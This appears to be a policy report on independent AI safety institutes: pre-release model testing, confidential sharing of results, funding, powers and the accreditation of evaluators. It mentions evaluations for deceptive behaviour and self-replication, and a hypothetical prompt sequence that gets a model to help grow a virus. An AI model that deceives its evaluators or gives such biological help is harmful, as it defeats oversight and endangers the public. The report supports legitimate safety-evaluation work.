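# Independent AI safety and security institutes: testing models before release and sharing the results in confidence

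## What is being proposed and what already exists

An AI safety institute, which some governments call an AI security institute, is a technical body that tests advanced AI models for weak safeguards and for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output and checking who holds an account. Britain opened the first state-backed institute in November 2023, and governments on several continents have since set up their own. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, in which a model's developer lets the institute examine it before customers or the public can use it. Most developers do this voluntarily, and no international rule sets out who else should receive the results.

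At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, a speaker on a panel about AI in science proposed that governments pay for an AI safety or security institute with technical credentials, independence and a formal relationship with government. Because the worry was biology, the institute would also need some link to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, or to the World Health Organization (WHO). It would assess models before release. The results would go to a network of credentialed bodies under tiered confidentiality, so that no state could keep them as its own property.

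The machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) names the speaker only as "P.T." The speaker is very probably P.T. Nhean, director of biosecurity at AI Safety Asia, a regional AI governance organisation. The panellist mentioned helping the research institute RAND Europe with recommendations on biological AI tools, and the United Nations University fellow's profile *P.T. Nhean* lists consulting work on a risk index for such tools. Atlantic Council and INHR's *AI Safety and Biosecurity in Asia* (2026), the registration form for another event at the same summit, also lists Nhean as a speaker. The proposal was a few sentences in reply to a moderator, with no budget or legal text.

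### Why test before release, and why share the results

The panellist first argues that checks are most useful before release, because a dangerous capability is hard to withdraw once a model is out. Withdrawal is hardest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone can then copy it, run it privately and remove its safeguards. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that Chinese developers in particular are producing more open-weight models, and that these models are difficult to control after release.

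A closed model runs only on its developer's servers, so the developer can add a filter or switch it off, although users keep what they have already learned from it. But closed models don't stay ahead for long. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. That measurement can't show whether biology follows a similar course. If it does, findings about a closed model also give perhaps half a year's warning of what anyone will be able to download.

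The panellist then compared biology with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency can oversee fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, because it is scarce, heavily regulated and partly trackable. Biological knowledge and materials are widely dispersed, have peaceful uses, are sold commercially and are almost impossible to trace, so inspectors would have few stocks to count. Another panellist, a biosecurity specialist, said that biosecurity has relied on inspecting facilities and controlling transfers of material, whereas AI shifts part of the risk to the design stage, which happens on a computer.

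That specialist cited a RAND count of more than 1,500 AI tools for biological design. Many are biological AI models, which learn mainly from biological data and perform tasks such as designing proteins. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Sana Zakaria (2026) of RAND Europe wrote that tools that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get round existing countermeasures. General-purpose chatbots raise a similar concern. Before the summit, Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm. The panellist also cited a study by the non-profit SecureBio in which a chatbot outperformed expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting.

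The contrast with uranium can be overstated. The biosecurity specialist pointed out that turning a design on a screen into a virus still takes a physical laboratory, and that governments still have some ways to control that step. The nuclear comparison therefore supports adding a check at the design stage, but it is no reason to give up the later checks. The specialist argued for combining several partial measures.

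The argument for sharing results is that models and pathogens both cross borders. If one government learns that a model gives real help with a dangerous virus and tells nobody, health ministries elsewhere cannot prepare, although their own citizens may be using the model. If a company withholds the same result, no government can prepare. American and Chinese firms build most of the strongest models, and a foreign institute can test them early only while the firm and its home government are willing. A dispute in 2026 showed this dependence, whether or not either company involved held anything back. In September, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. By 12 October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on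 Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) was relaying a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request.

Sharing might also reveal failures that one country's testers miss. A third panellist described a Southeast Asian safety benchmark on which leading models, trained mostly on Western data, failed on a substantial share of the risks covered. An institute in London or Washington has no particular reason to find those failures.

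In the exchange that Digital Watch recorded, the panellist from AI Safety Asia called open-source tools essential for poorer research systems and thought it a serious mistake to equate openness with danger. The panellist wanted rules based on what a model can do, with fuller access for defensive work given to vetted researchers, much as banks check who their customers are. The panellist also acknowledged that reassessing the risks every six months, as the RAND Europe work recommended, would take significant public money from several governments together. The biosecurity specialist had deeper doubts, warning that safety rules written in rich countries can become an empty formality in institutions without the staff to apply them, and that one authority in Delhi could not oversee all of Indian science. These doubts count against a single central institute, though less against a network of them.

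### Testing, auditing, certifying and licensing

Testing, auditing, certifying and licensing are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Testing means running the model and measuring what it does. For instance, a team gives it virology problems, or tries to persuade it to answer requests it would normally refuse, and records what happens. Even an alarming result can have no consequences. Auditing means checking the developer's conduct against a rule or a promise, for instance whether the company ran the tests that its own safety policy requires. Certifying means formally stating that the model, or the company's way of working, meets a published standard, so somebody has to write the standard first. Licensing means that a public authority gives permission for release, which is illegal without it. The authority can base a licence on paperwork alone, without any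 testing.

The February proposal covers testing but leaves open who would act on a bad result, and how. Capability thresholds usually link test results to decisions. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or someone must decide whether release can go ahead. Britain has well-regarded testers, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including missing risk thresholds, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no power to halt a deployment.

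An evaluator is whoever carries out a test, whether an institute, a non-profit or a firm. Accreditation is formal recognition that an evaluator is competent to do a stated kind of test, so accreditation for hacking tests would not show competence in virology tests. One way to establish competence is a proficiency test, in which an examiner gives the evaluator material with a known correct result and checks whether the evaluator reaches it. Designation is an authority's decision that a particular evaluator may act under a law or treaty, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it. An independent verification organisation is an evaluator outside government that a public authority has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. The panellist's call for technical credentials could refer to accreditation, designation or simply a good reputation, which is what evaluators mostly rely on at present.

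Under tiered confidentiality, different audiences receive different parts of a finding, depending on how sensitive each part is and who needs it. Suppose testers find a sequence of prompts that gets a model to correct someone's mistakes in growing a virus. The public might learn that the model crossed a threshold, and health ministries might learn which family of viruses was involved. Only the developer and a few vetted evaluators would see the prompts. Those vetted people and bodies make up the trusted network. The prompts are an information hazard, meaning true information that creates risk by spreading. Publishing everything would spread the method, and keeping everything secret would prevent outsiders from preparing or checking the testers' work.

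### Bodies that already do part of this

Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to the proposal. It is a directorate of the government's science department, which gives it the formal tie to government, and it recruited heavily from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, the most advanced of their time. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users work towards biological weapons, and none remained at release. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, the institute was the only tester outside the United States with access. Within a week it published a warning about the model's hacking ability that other governments could read.

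However, no law lets the institute compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The parliamentary committee added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even with such powers, the institute would be independent of the companies but would still answer to ministers.

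The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It also has ties to government and early access to models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI evaluates models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release under voluntary agreements, with officials from other agencies taking part, sometimes in classified settings. According to the same report, it was unclear what standards CAISI would apply. Its director resigned in July after three months in office (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

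A presidential order of June 2026 added a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before "trusted partners" receive them. These partners are companies that get early use of a model, not a trusted network that receives findings. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing the partners. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that when the White House finalised the tests in August, an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing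 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. From the outside, the arrangement appears to have only one tier of confidentiality.

The obvious starting point for the network is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched in 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It gives government testers a permanent way to communicate with one another. It is not based on a treaty and has no authority over developers, and members do not have to pass a proficiency test to join. China was not a founder but has since created its own institute.

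The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British institute lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. But the Act does not require developers to have their models tested by the Office before release.

Non-government evaluators have the opposite strengths, namely specialist skill and independence from any government. METR, in Berkeley, tests how far models can act and copy themselves without human help; Apollo Research, in London, looks for deceptive behaviour; and SecureBio focuses on biology. But they depend on developers for early access, and no public authority has to act on what they find. Funding from developers can also compromise an evaluator. Liu would bring federally funded research centres into the American process partly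 because they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

No institute yet has a link to the Biological Weapons Convention or the WHO, as the panellist acknowledged. The natural host for an institute would be a treaty body, a standing organisation or secretariat that carries out a treaty for its member states. But the Convention has only a small support unit and no inspectors. A new treaty could create another treaty body. The House of Commons committee has called for evidence on how Britain might secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027.

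## Who runs the institute, who pays for it and what powers it has

The panellist in New Delhi wanted an institute that was independent and also had a formal relationship with government. That relationship brings public money, classified intelligence and access to people who can act on a bad result, but it also threatens the institute's independence by giving ministers a way to pressure the testers. Existing institutes and proposals for new ones fall into roughly four types.

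| | Unit inside a ministry | Agency set up by statute | Licensed private evaluators | Intergovernmental body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | Ministers or senior officials | Usually ministers, for a fixed term and under rules in the statute | Each evaluator's own board; the public authority decides only whether the evaluator may act | Member states |
| Who sets the test agenda | The ministry, within what developers will agree to | The agency, within its legal remit | Lawmakers and a standards body set the scope; the evaluator writes the test plan | Member states, through a governing board |
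| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Developers, directly or through a fund | Member states, through contributions |
| What access the law guarantees | None in Britain or the United States; a legal right in the EU | Whatever the statute compels | Whatever the law compels; otherwise what the developer allows | Whatever the developers' home states allow |
| What follows a bad result | Advice to the developer and to ministers; in the EU, possibly a restriction or recall | Anything from published advice to a ban | A report to a regulator or court, which decides | A report to member states, which decide |

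### Four ways to set it up

Most existing institutes are units inside a government department, largely because a minister can create one without passing a law. Their staff can work with intelligence agencies and report worrying results directly to the people in charge. But the minister can just as easily change the unit's remit, cut its budget or replace its head. Government pay is also a disadvantage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political shifts, funding restrictions and public-sector salary caps.

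A statute can fix an agency's purpose, funding and terms of office, so a minister who dislikes its findings has to go back to parliament to change any of these. An agency's independence from ministers is separate from its power over developers, and British groups propose different combinations of the two. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants the AI Security Institute to become an arm's-length technical body that improves evaluation methods, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments, but does not regulate. ControlAI, a campaign group, would make the same institute a regulator that enforces safety standards, but keep it under the science department. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear, according to MLex's *UK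 AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

Under the licensing model, firms and non-profits do the testing and a public authority decides which of them may do it. Several American states have begun to set up such schemes. Kalkar and colleagues divide the work so that nobody oversees themselves. Lawmakers decide which risks call for an independent test, and a standards body decides what counts as a proper test. A designation body approves evaluators and reviews their work but does no testing itself. The evaluator reports evidence, and a regulator or court decides what to do about it. This lets evaluators specialise, which matters when few people can test a model on virology. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement needs many institutions that do not yet exist. It would also give more organisations access to dangerous findings.

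Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency, an intergovernmental body that would grow out of the network of national institutes. The institutes would run the first evaluations, governments would agree safeguards at AI summits, and the agency would later monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. It would mostly check national regulators, who would check the developers. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

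That penalty works only if dangerous models need enormous, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be less effective if algorithms improved sharply or companies learned to spread training across many sites. Specialist biological models often need far less computing power than a leading chatbot, so a chip embargo would have little effect on them. The intergovernmental model comes closest to meeting the panellist's hope that no state would own the results, but it is also the least like anything that exists now.

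### Independent of whom?

Barring an institute from taking developers' money does not protect it from interference by a minister. Safeguards against both do little for its independence if all its staff trained in the same few laboratories.

Developers can influence an evaluator by paying it or by controlling what it sees. Public funding removes only the first. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of the models and demanded results in very little time. A publicly funded tester without legal powers could face the same treatment.

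Public bodies can have conflicts of interest as well. The chair of ARIA, Britain's public agency for ambitious research, was taking a senior role at Anthropic while keeping the public post. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Onwurah also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve. ARIA does not test models before release, but an institute that recruits from the laboratories will face the same question about its own staff.

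An institute's independence from the government of the day matters most when that government is in a dispute with a company. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. It was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were punishing the company more than responding to a danger. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also distrusts the administration's motives but allows that the action may have been legitimate. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was, because the government kept so much of its reasoning secret.

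Secrecy of this kind also makes results harder to share. A contributor to the online journal Tech Policy Press predicted that very few foreign governments would trust the National Security Agency to certify AI systems for their use. For members of the February proposal's network to accept another member's findings, they need some assurance that that member's government did not write them.

A shared outlook is harder to see because it can exist without payments or threats. Kalkar and colleagues draw on work by Miranda Bogen and two co-authors for the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found that many evaluators share social and professional networks with laboratory staff, along with similar ideas about which AI risks matter. They warn of a "monoculture". Evaluators who worry about the same dangers tend to test for those and overlook the same others.

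Kalkar and colleagues would add people affected by a system, and experts on the setting in which it is used, to the evaluation teams. Evaluators would record their plan before testing starts and later keep the results of planned tests separate from anything they found while exploring. These measures make a slanted choice easier to spot afterwards, but Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good way to detect ideological conflicts in advance.

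Kalkar and colleagues regard the present focus on catastrophic risk as partly the developers' agenda, and they want evaluators to spend more time on everyday harms, such as those from software that screens job applicants. That criticism has less force against an institute whose whole purpose is to prevent biological weapons, but their point about recruitment still applies. A hospital microbiologist in Jakarta would probably choose different tests from someone in London who used to work for an AI developer. But the institute can't simply turn away everyone who has worked for a developer, since many of the people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities learned to do it in those jobs.

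### Putting a fund between the payer and the evaluator

When a developer picks and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient because it wants the next contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got excellent ratings, and investors relied on those ratings.

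Under their alternative, developers would still pay but would no longer have a choice. The law would require them to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models will create for evaluators. A fund administrator would collect the fees. It would sit under the body that designates evaluators but be governed separately, and neither developers nor evaluators could take part in governing it. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, and independent auditors would check the accounts every year.

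Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan that names the model version, the question, the methods and the evidence they need. An allocation committee would first rule out bidders that were not competent or secure enough, then compare the prices of the rest. If several qualified, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a friendlier one. The administrator would pay the evaluator in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered the final assessment. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures. The administrator would not see the findings, since knowing them might affect how it treated the evaluator.

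The fund would have five accounts. Four would cover ordinary evaluations, public reporting, administration, and grants for new evaluators and shared test methods. The fifth would be a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting models after a fix. Written criteria would determine when the reserve is spent, and neither the companies that paid into the fund nor the original evaluator could veto the spending. Without a reserve, rechecking a disputed result would have to wait until someone offered to pay for it, most likely the developer that disliked the result.

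Most parts of this arrangement have precedents. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, is a more cautionary example. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, and the trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. If nothing obliges a company to pay again, an irrevocable payment gives an evaluator only a few years of independence.

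The audit board draws its income from thousands of companies, whereas a fund for frontier AI would depend on a handful of very large ones, so a single refusal to pay could cause a serious shortfall. Kalkar and colleagues therefore have good reason to ask for advance payment, legal enforcement and spare reserves. They don't estimate the fees, and they work for organisations in the evaluation business, which might receive some of the money. Many biological design tools come from academic groups that earn nothing from them and could hardly pay for a virology evaluation, so taxpayers or foundations would probably have to cover those tests. A compulsory levy could also fund a public institute instead of private evaluators, giving it an income that neither a developer nor an annoyed minister could easily cut.

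### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies, with employee-like privileges and access to models before release. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to build a full evaluation practice.

An outside tester who can only send questions to a finished model learns little about how the developer trained it, what the safeguards are meant to do or which problems the staff already know about. A tester embedded at the company could read internal test records and interview the engineers. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that the two companies' expansion of outside evaluation left many questions open about the state of the science and the field's independence; better access helps with the scientific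 questions.

The arrangement does badly on independence. Kalkar and colleagues count the Accenture partnership among the evaluations that a developer commissions and pays for, so it keeps the incentive that spoiled the credit ratings. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law stops auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. That rule would be demanding for a consultancy, whose business is selling advice. People who work beside laboratory staff every day are also likely to drift towards the laboratory's view of what is dangerous.

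Access depends on Anthropic's promise in October to give "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues find vague. Under their scheme, an arbitrator with binding powers would settle disputes over access. An evaluator who still could not see enough would report that the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not obtain a pass by withholding information. An embedded evaluator has no such arbitrator.

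Kalkar and colleagues report that, within weeks of the September promises, tensions over who may publish findings were threatening the evaluators' independence. If a developer can hold back a bad report, readers can't learn anything from the absence of bad reports. The problem is worse with biological findings, because the developer will sometimes be right that a detail is too dangerous to publish, and it can use the same argument to withhold a finding that is merely embarrassing. Kalkar and colleagues would let the company respond, fix the fault and dispute the result, but not suppress or alter it, and any unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which details are too dangerous to publish.

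An institute could still embed its own staff in a laboratory. In some countries, bank supervisors work inside the largest banks, but the state employs them and they report to it. Similar terms could give an institute access without making it dependent on the laboratory.

### From advice to veto

The weakest kind of institute can only advise, and the developer may ignore it. A stronger one can demand documents, and a still stronger one can demand the model itself. A regulator might also set conditions for release, such as a better filter, or order a model off the market after release. Under the strongest powers, developers need permission to release any model.

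Britain's AI Security Institute can only advise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in a report on 18 November 2026 that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned in 2024 about reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to such tests at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

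Better testing could not close several of the committee's ten gaps. Developers have no legal duty to produce evidence of safety before release or to report incidents. Controls on their internal use of unreleased models are insufficient, as is protection for employees who raise the alarm. The committee wants the government to close each gap, and suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Like Kalkar and colleagues, it sees the institute's role as supplying evidence for others to use in making decisions. It would leave decisions about acceptable risk with ministers, who answer to Parliament.

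The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them. It called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). The government had committed to very little by then. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the business committee in a letter that month that the government was still considering the full range of potential interventions. The inspection power that ministers have proposed would let Britain compel access, but a foreign company with little presence in Britain might withdraw from the market rather than comply.

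**The United States.** American testing also began as voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted models to CAISI before June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In May the White House drafted an order that reportedly asked developers for up to 90 days' access. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House withdrew the draft on 21 May after the president reportedly worried that it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

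The order the president signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, notes that the order offers developers protection for confidential information and intellectual property, and lets them help choose the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the classified hacking assessment also determines which models the order covers. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thought this definition of covered models would be the hardest part of the order to carry out.

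The order also rules out any mandatory licensing or "preclearance", meaning official permission before release. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) saw the basic structure of a workable system in the order but regretted that the president had not made it compulsory. Another commentary in Just Security, a legal forum, argued that he could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him.

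Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took another route and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, but it ended all public access until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch of GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the OpenAI case as evidence that the government had not simply singled out Anthropic.

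The framework that the White House completed in August is formally voluntary and covers only tests of hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stressed that the government was inviting companies to take part, not compelling them. Conner thinks the word "voluntary" means little after June because, although no single step amounted to a licence, a developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), from a think tank well to the right of Conner's, reaches the same conclusion. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, still asked which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

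"Licensing" describes the pressure on companies well, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. A licence applicant normally knows the standard and can appeal against a refusal. Here the intervention against Anthropic came after release and the one against OpenAI came before, and neither company had a published test to pass. Two cases within a month are also little evidence of how the August framework works. Some of the secrecy seems unnecessary. A contributor to Tech Policy Press suggested that officials could keep the test questions classified but publish the ability level that triggers a review, so that developers would at least know whether the rules applied to them.

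**The European Union.** The EU AI Office has the strongest written powers of the three. These powers formally belong to the European Commission, which appoints the Office's head and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents leave compliance in doubt or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code.

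Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer add safeguards where an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses a request, or refuses access, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

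Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also run their own adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before release, but the Office can order them to withdraw a model afterwards. That power is nearly useless once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

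Neither the American nor the European rules fit the worry about biology that prompted the February proposal. The American benchmark measures hacking, so a model could give dangerous help with a biological virus and still fall outside the order. The European rules apply to general-purpose models, so they probably don't cover a specialist model that only designs proteins.

### Should the institute be able to stop a release?

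The argument for an advisory institute is mostly about trust. The Tony Blair Institute fears that turning the British institute into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. A developer gets useful advice if it brings in a tester early and admits where the model is weak, but it has a reason to volunteer less if that tester can block the launch. The British institute's work on GPT-5, which it did without legal powers, partly supports this argument.

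Voluntary access is fragile, though, and some developers reportedly failed to provide it in 2024. A legal right of access would at least have given American companies a reason to resist the White House's September request about British testers. The worry about candour is harder to answer. Letting evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient makes withholding information less attractive, but only if somebody refuses to treat that finding as a pass.

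Speed is another argument for keeping the institute advisory. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months. A 30-day test takes up half of that gap, and the 90-day period in the abandoned American draft would have been longer than the whole gap. A formal veto would add hearings and appeals. However, GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general clearance in 12 days, so governments can evidently decide quickly. That government acted without published rules, though, and following rules takes up much of the time in such decisions.

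People who want a power to stop releases point to cases where advice fails. A company under commercial pressure may disagree with the testers, and if it then publishes the model's weights, nobody can reverse the decision. The business committee listed both problems among the gaps it identified. Some developers also accept the principle. According to Transformer's article, Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

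The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a government standing between a company and its revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. It might first ask for security tests and later for changes to the model's answers about politics. After June 2026, this fear is no longer purely theoretical. Conner shares it but wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) adds that any American licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

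The conditions for using such a power need as much care as the limits on it. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. The event would have to be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. That casualty threshold is not especially high for a biological attack, and the word "imminent" is a greater obstacle. A test before release might show that a model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen, but it can hardly show that an attack is about to happen. Read strictly, the bill would rarely let the government stop a model based on a pre-release test.

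Much of the disagreement eases if the institute tests models and another authority decides whether they can be released. The institute would have a legal right to see the model and a duty to report, while a minister or regulator, subject to the courts, could delay a release. Developers would still be somewhat less candid, since they would know the report was going to that authority. Belfield suggests that a regulator, rather than simply approving or refusing a release, could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training first, and for a closed model those will often be enough. A power to refuse outright matters most for open weights, though no British or American authority could stop a Chinese developer from publishing them.

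## How an evaluator earns and keeps its credential

A minister who delays a model's release because of a test result usually can't check the test, and neither can a foreign health ministry that receives only a summary. Both need reason to believe that the evaluator can find a dangerous capability if it is there, gains nothing from finding or missing it, and will keep the details secret. An evaluator may meet one of these requirements and fail another, so a useful credential has to be based on a separate check of each.

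### Checking skill, independence and secrecy

The usual check on skill is accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment, records and methods, then lists the tests the laboratory is competent to do. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers organisations that run proficiency tests. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning its internal policies and procedures, so an auditor could meet it without measuring whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

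Even the laboratory standard leaves a gap because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, an evaluator can properly apply a method that doesn't support its conclusion. For instance, it might run a multiple-choice virology quiz flawlessly but learn little about whether the model would help a beginner in the lab. The researchers want separate institutions to test the methods, much as American drug regulators ask for data showing that an analytical procedure suits its purpose.

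An evaluator's independence depends on conflict-of-interest rules, which limit who may own, pay or employ it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal ties, as financial auditors must. It also describes rotation as a way to stop an evaluator from growing too familiar with one developer, but rotation only works where there are several qualified evaluators.

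Security vetting checks whether an evaluator can protect confidential material. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designating authority, or a contractor it trusts, check the evaluator's premises, computer systems and staff. An evaluator that mishandled confidential material could lose its designation and face legal action. Contracts can also limit copying files off site and set rules for deleting notes, although Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes can undermine the assessment. A government can also require security clearance for its own testers, but one state's clearance may not reassure another.

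### How the OPCW designates its laboratories

The best-developed precedent comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning these weapons. When its inspectors bring back soil from the site of an alleged attack, governments with opposing interests have to accept the laboratory's findings, so the OPCW sends such samples only to laboratories it has designated.

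According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a new laboratory typically begins with a competency test, which prepares it for the official proficiency tests. It also needs accreditation, normally to ISO/IEC 17025, for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds; accreditation for general chemistry is not enough. In the proficiency tests, the laboratory has to process and analyse samples, record who handled them and report its results in the required form. Environmental and biomedical samples have separate tests and designations. The OPCW runs both schemes under ISO/IEC 17043 accreditation, so an outside body checks how it runs the tests.

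The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) gives the rule for designation. A laboratory must have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests and performed successfully in its last three. Success means three A grades, or two As and one B. A designated laboratory must normally take at least one test every calendar year.

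In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries held the environmental designation, but 4 of them were temporarily suspended. The OPCW publishes every laboratory's grades, and exactly four laboratories fall short of the rule. The Polish laboratory got two As and then a C. One of India's two laboratories and Japan's only laboratory each got two Cs and then a B. The Romanian laboratory got a D, then a C, then a B.

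After an unsuccessful test, the OPCW can suspend a laboratory or withdraw its designation. In both cases it stops sending the laboratory real samples, though the laboratory may still do other work for the organisation. Under the three-test rule, a C counts against a laboratory until it has taken three more tests. The laboratories in India, Japan and Romania would need As in their next two tests. The Polish laboratory would need three good results in a row, which would take it into 2027 at the usual two tests a year.

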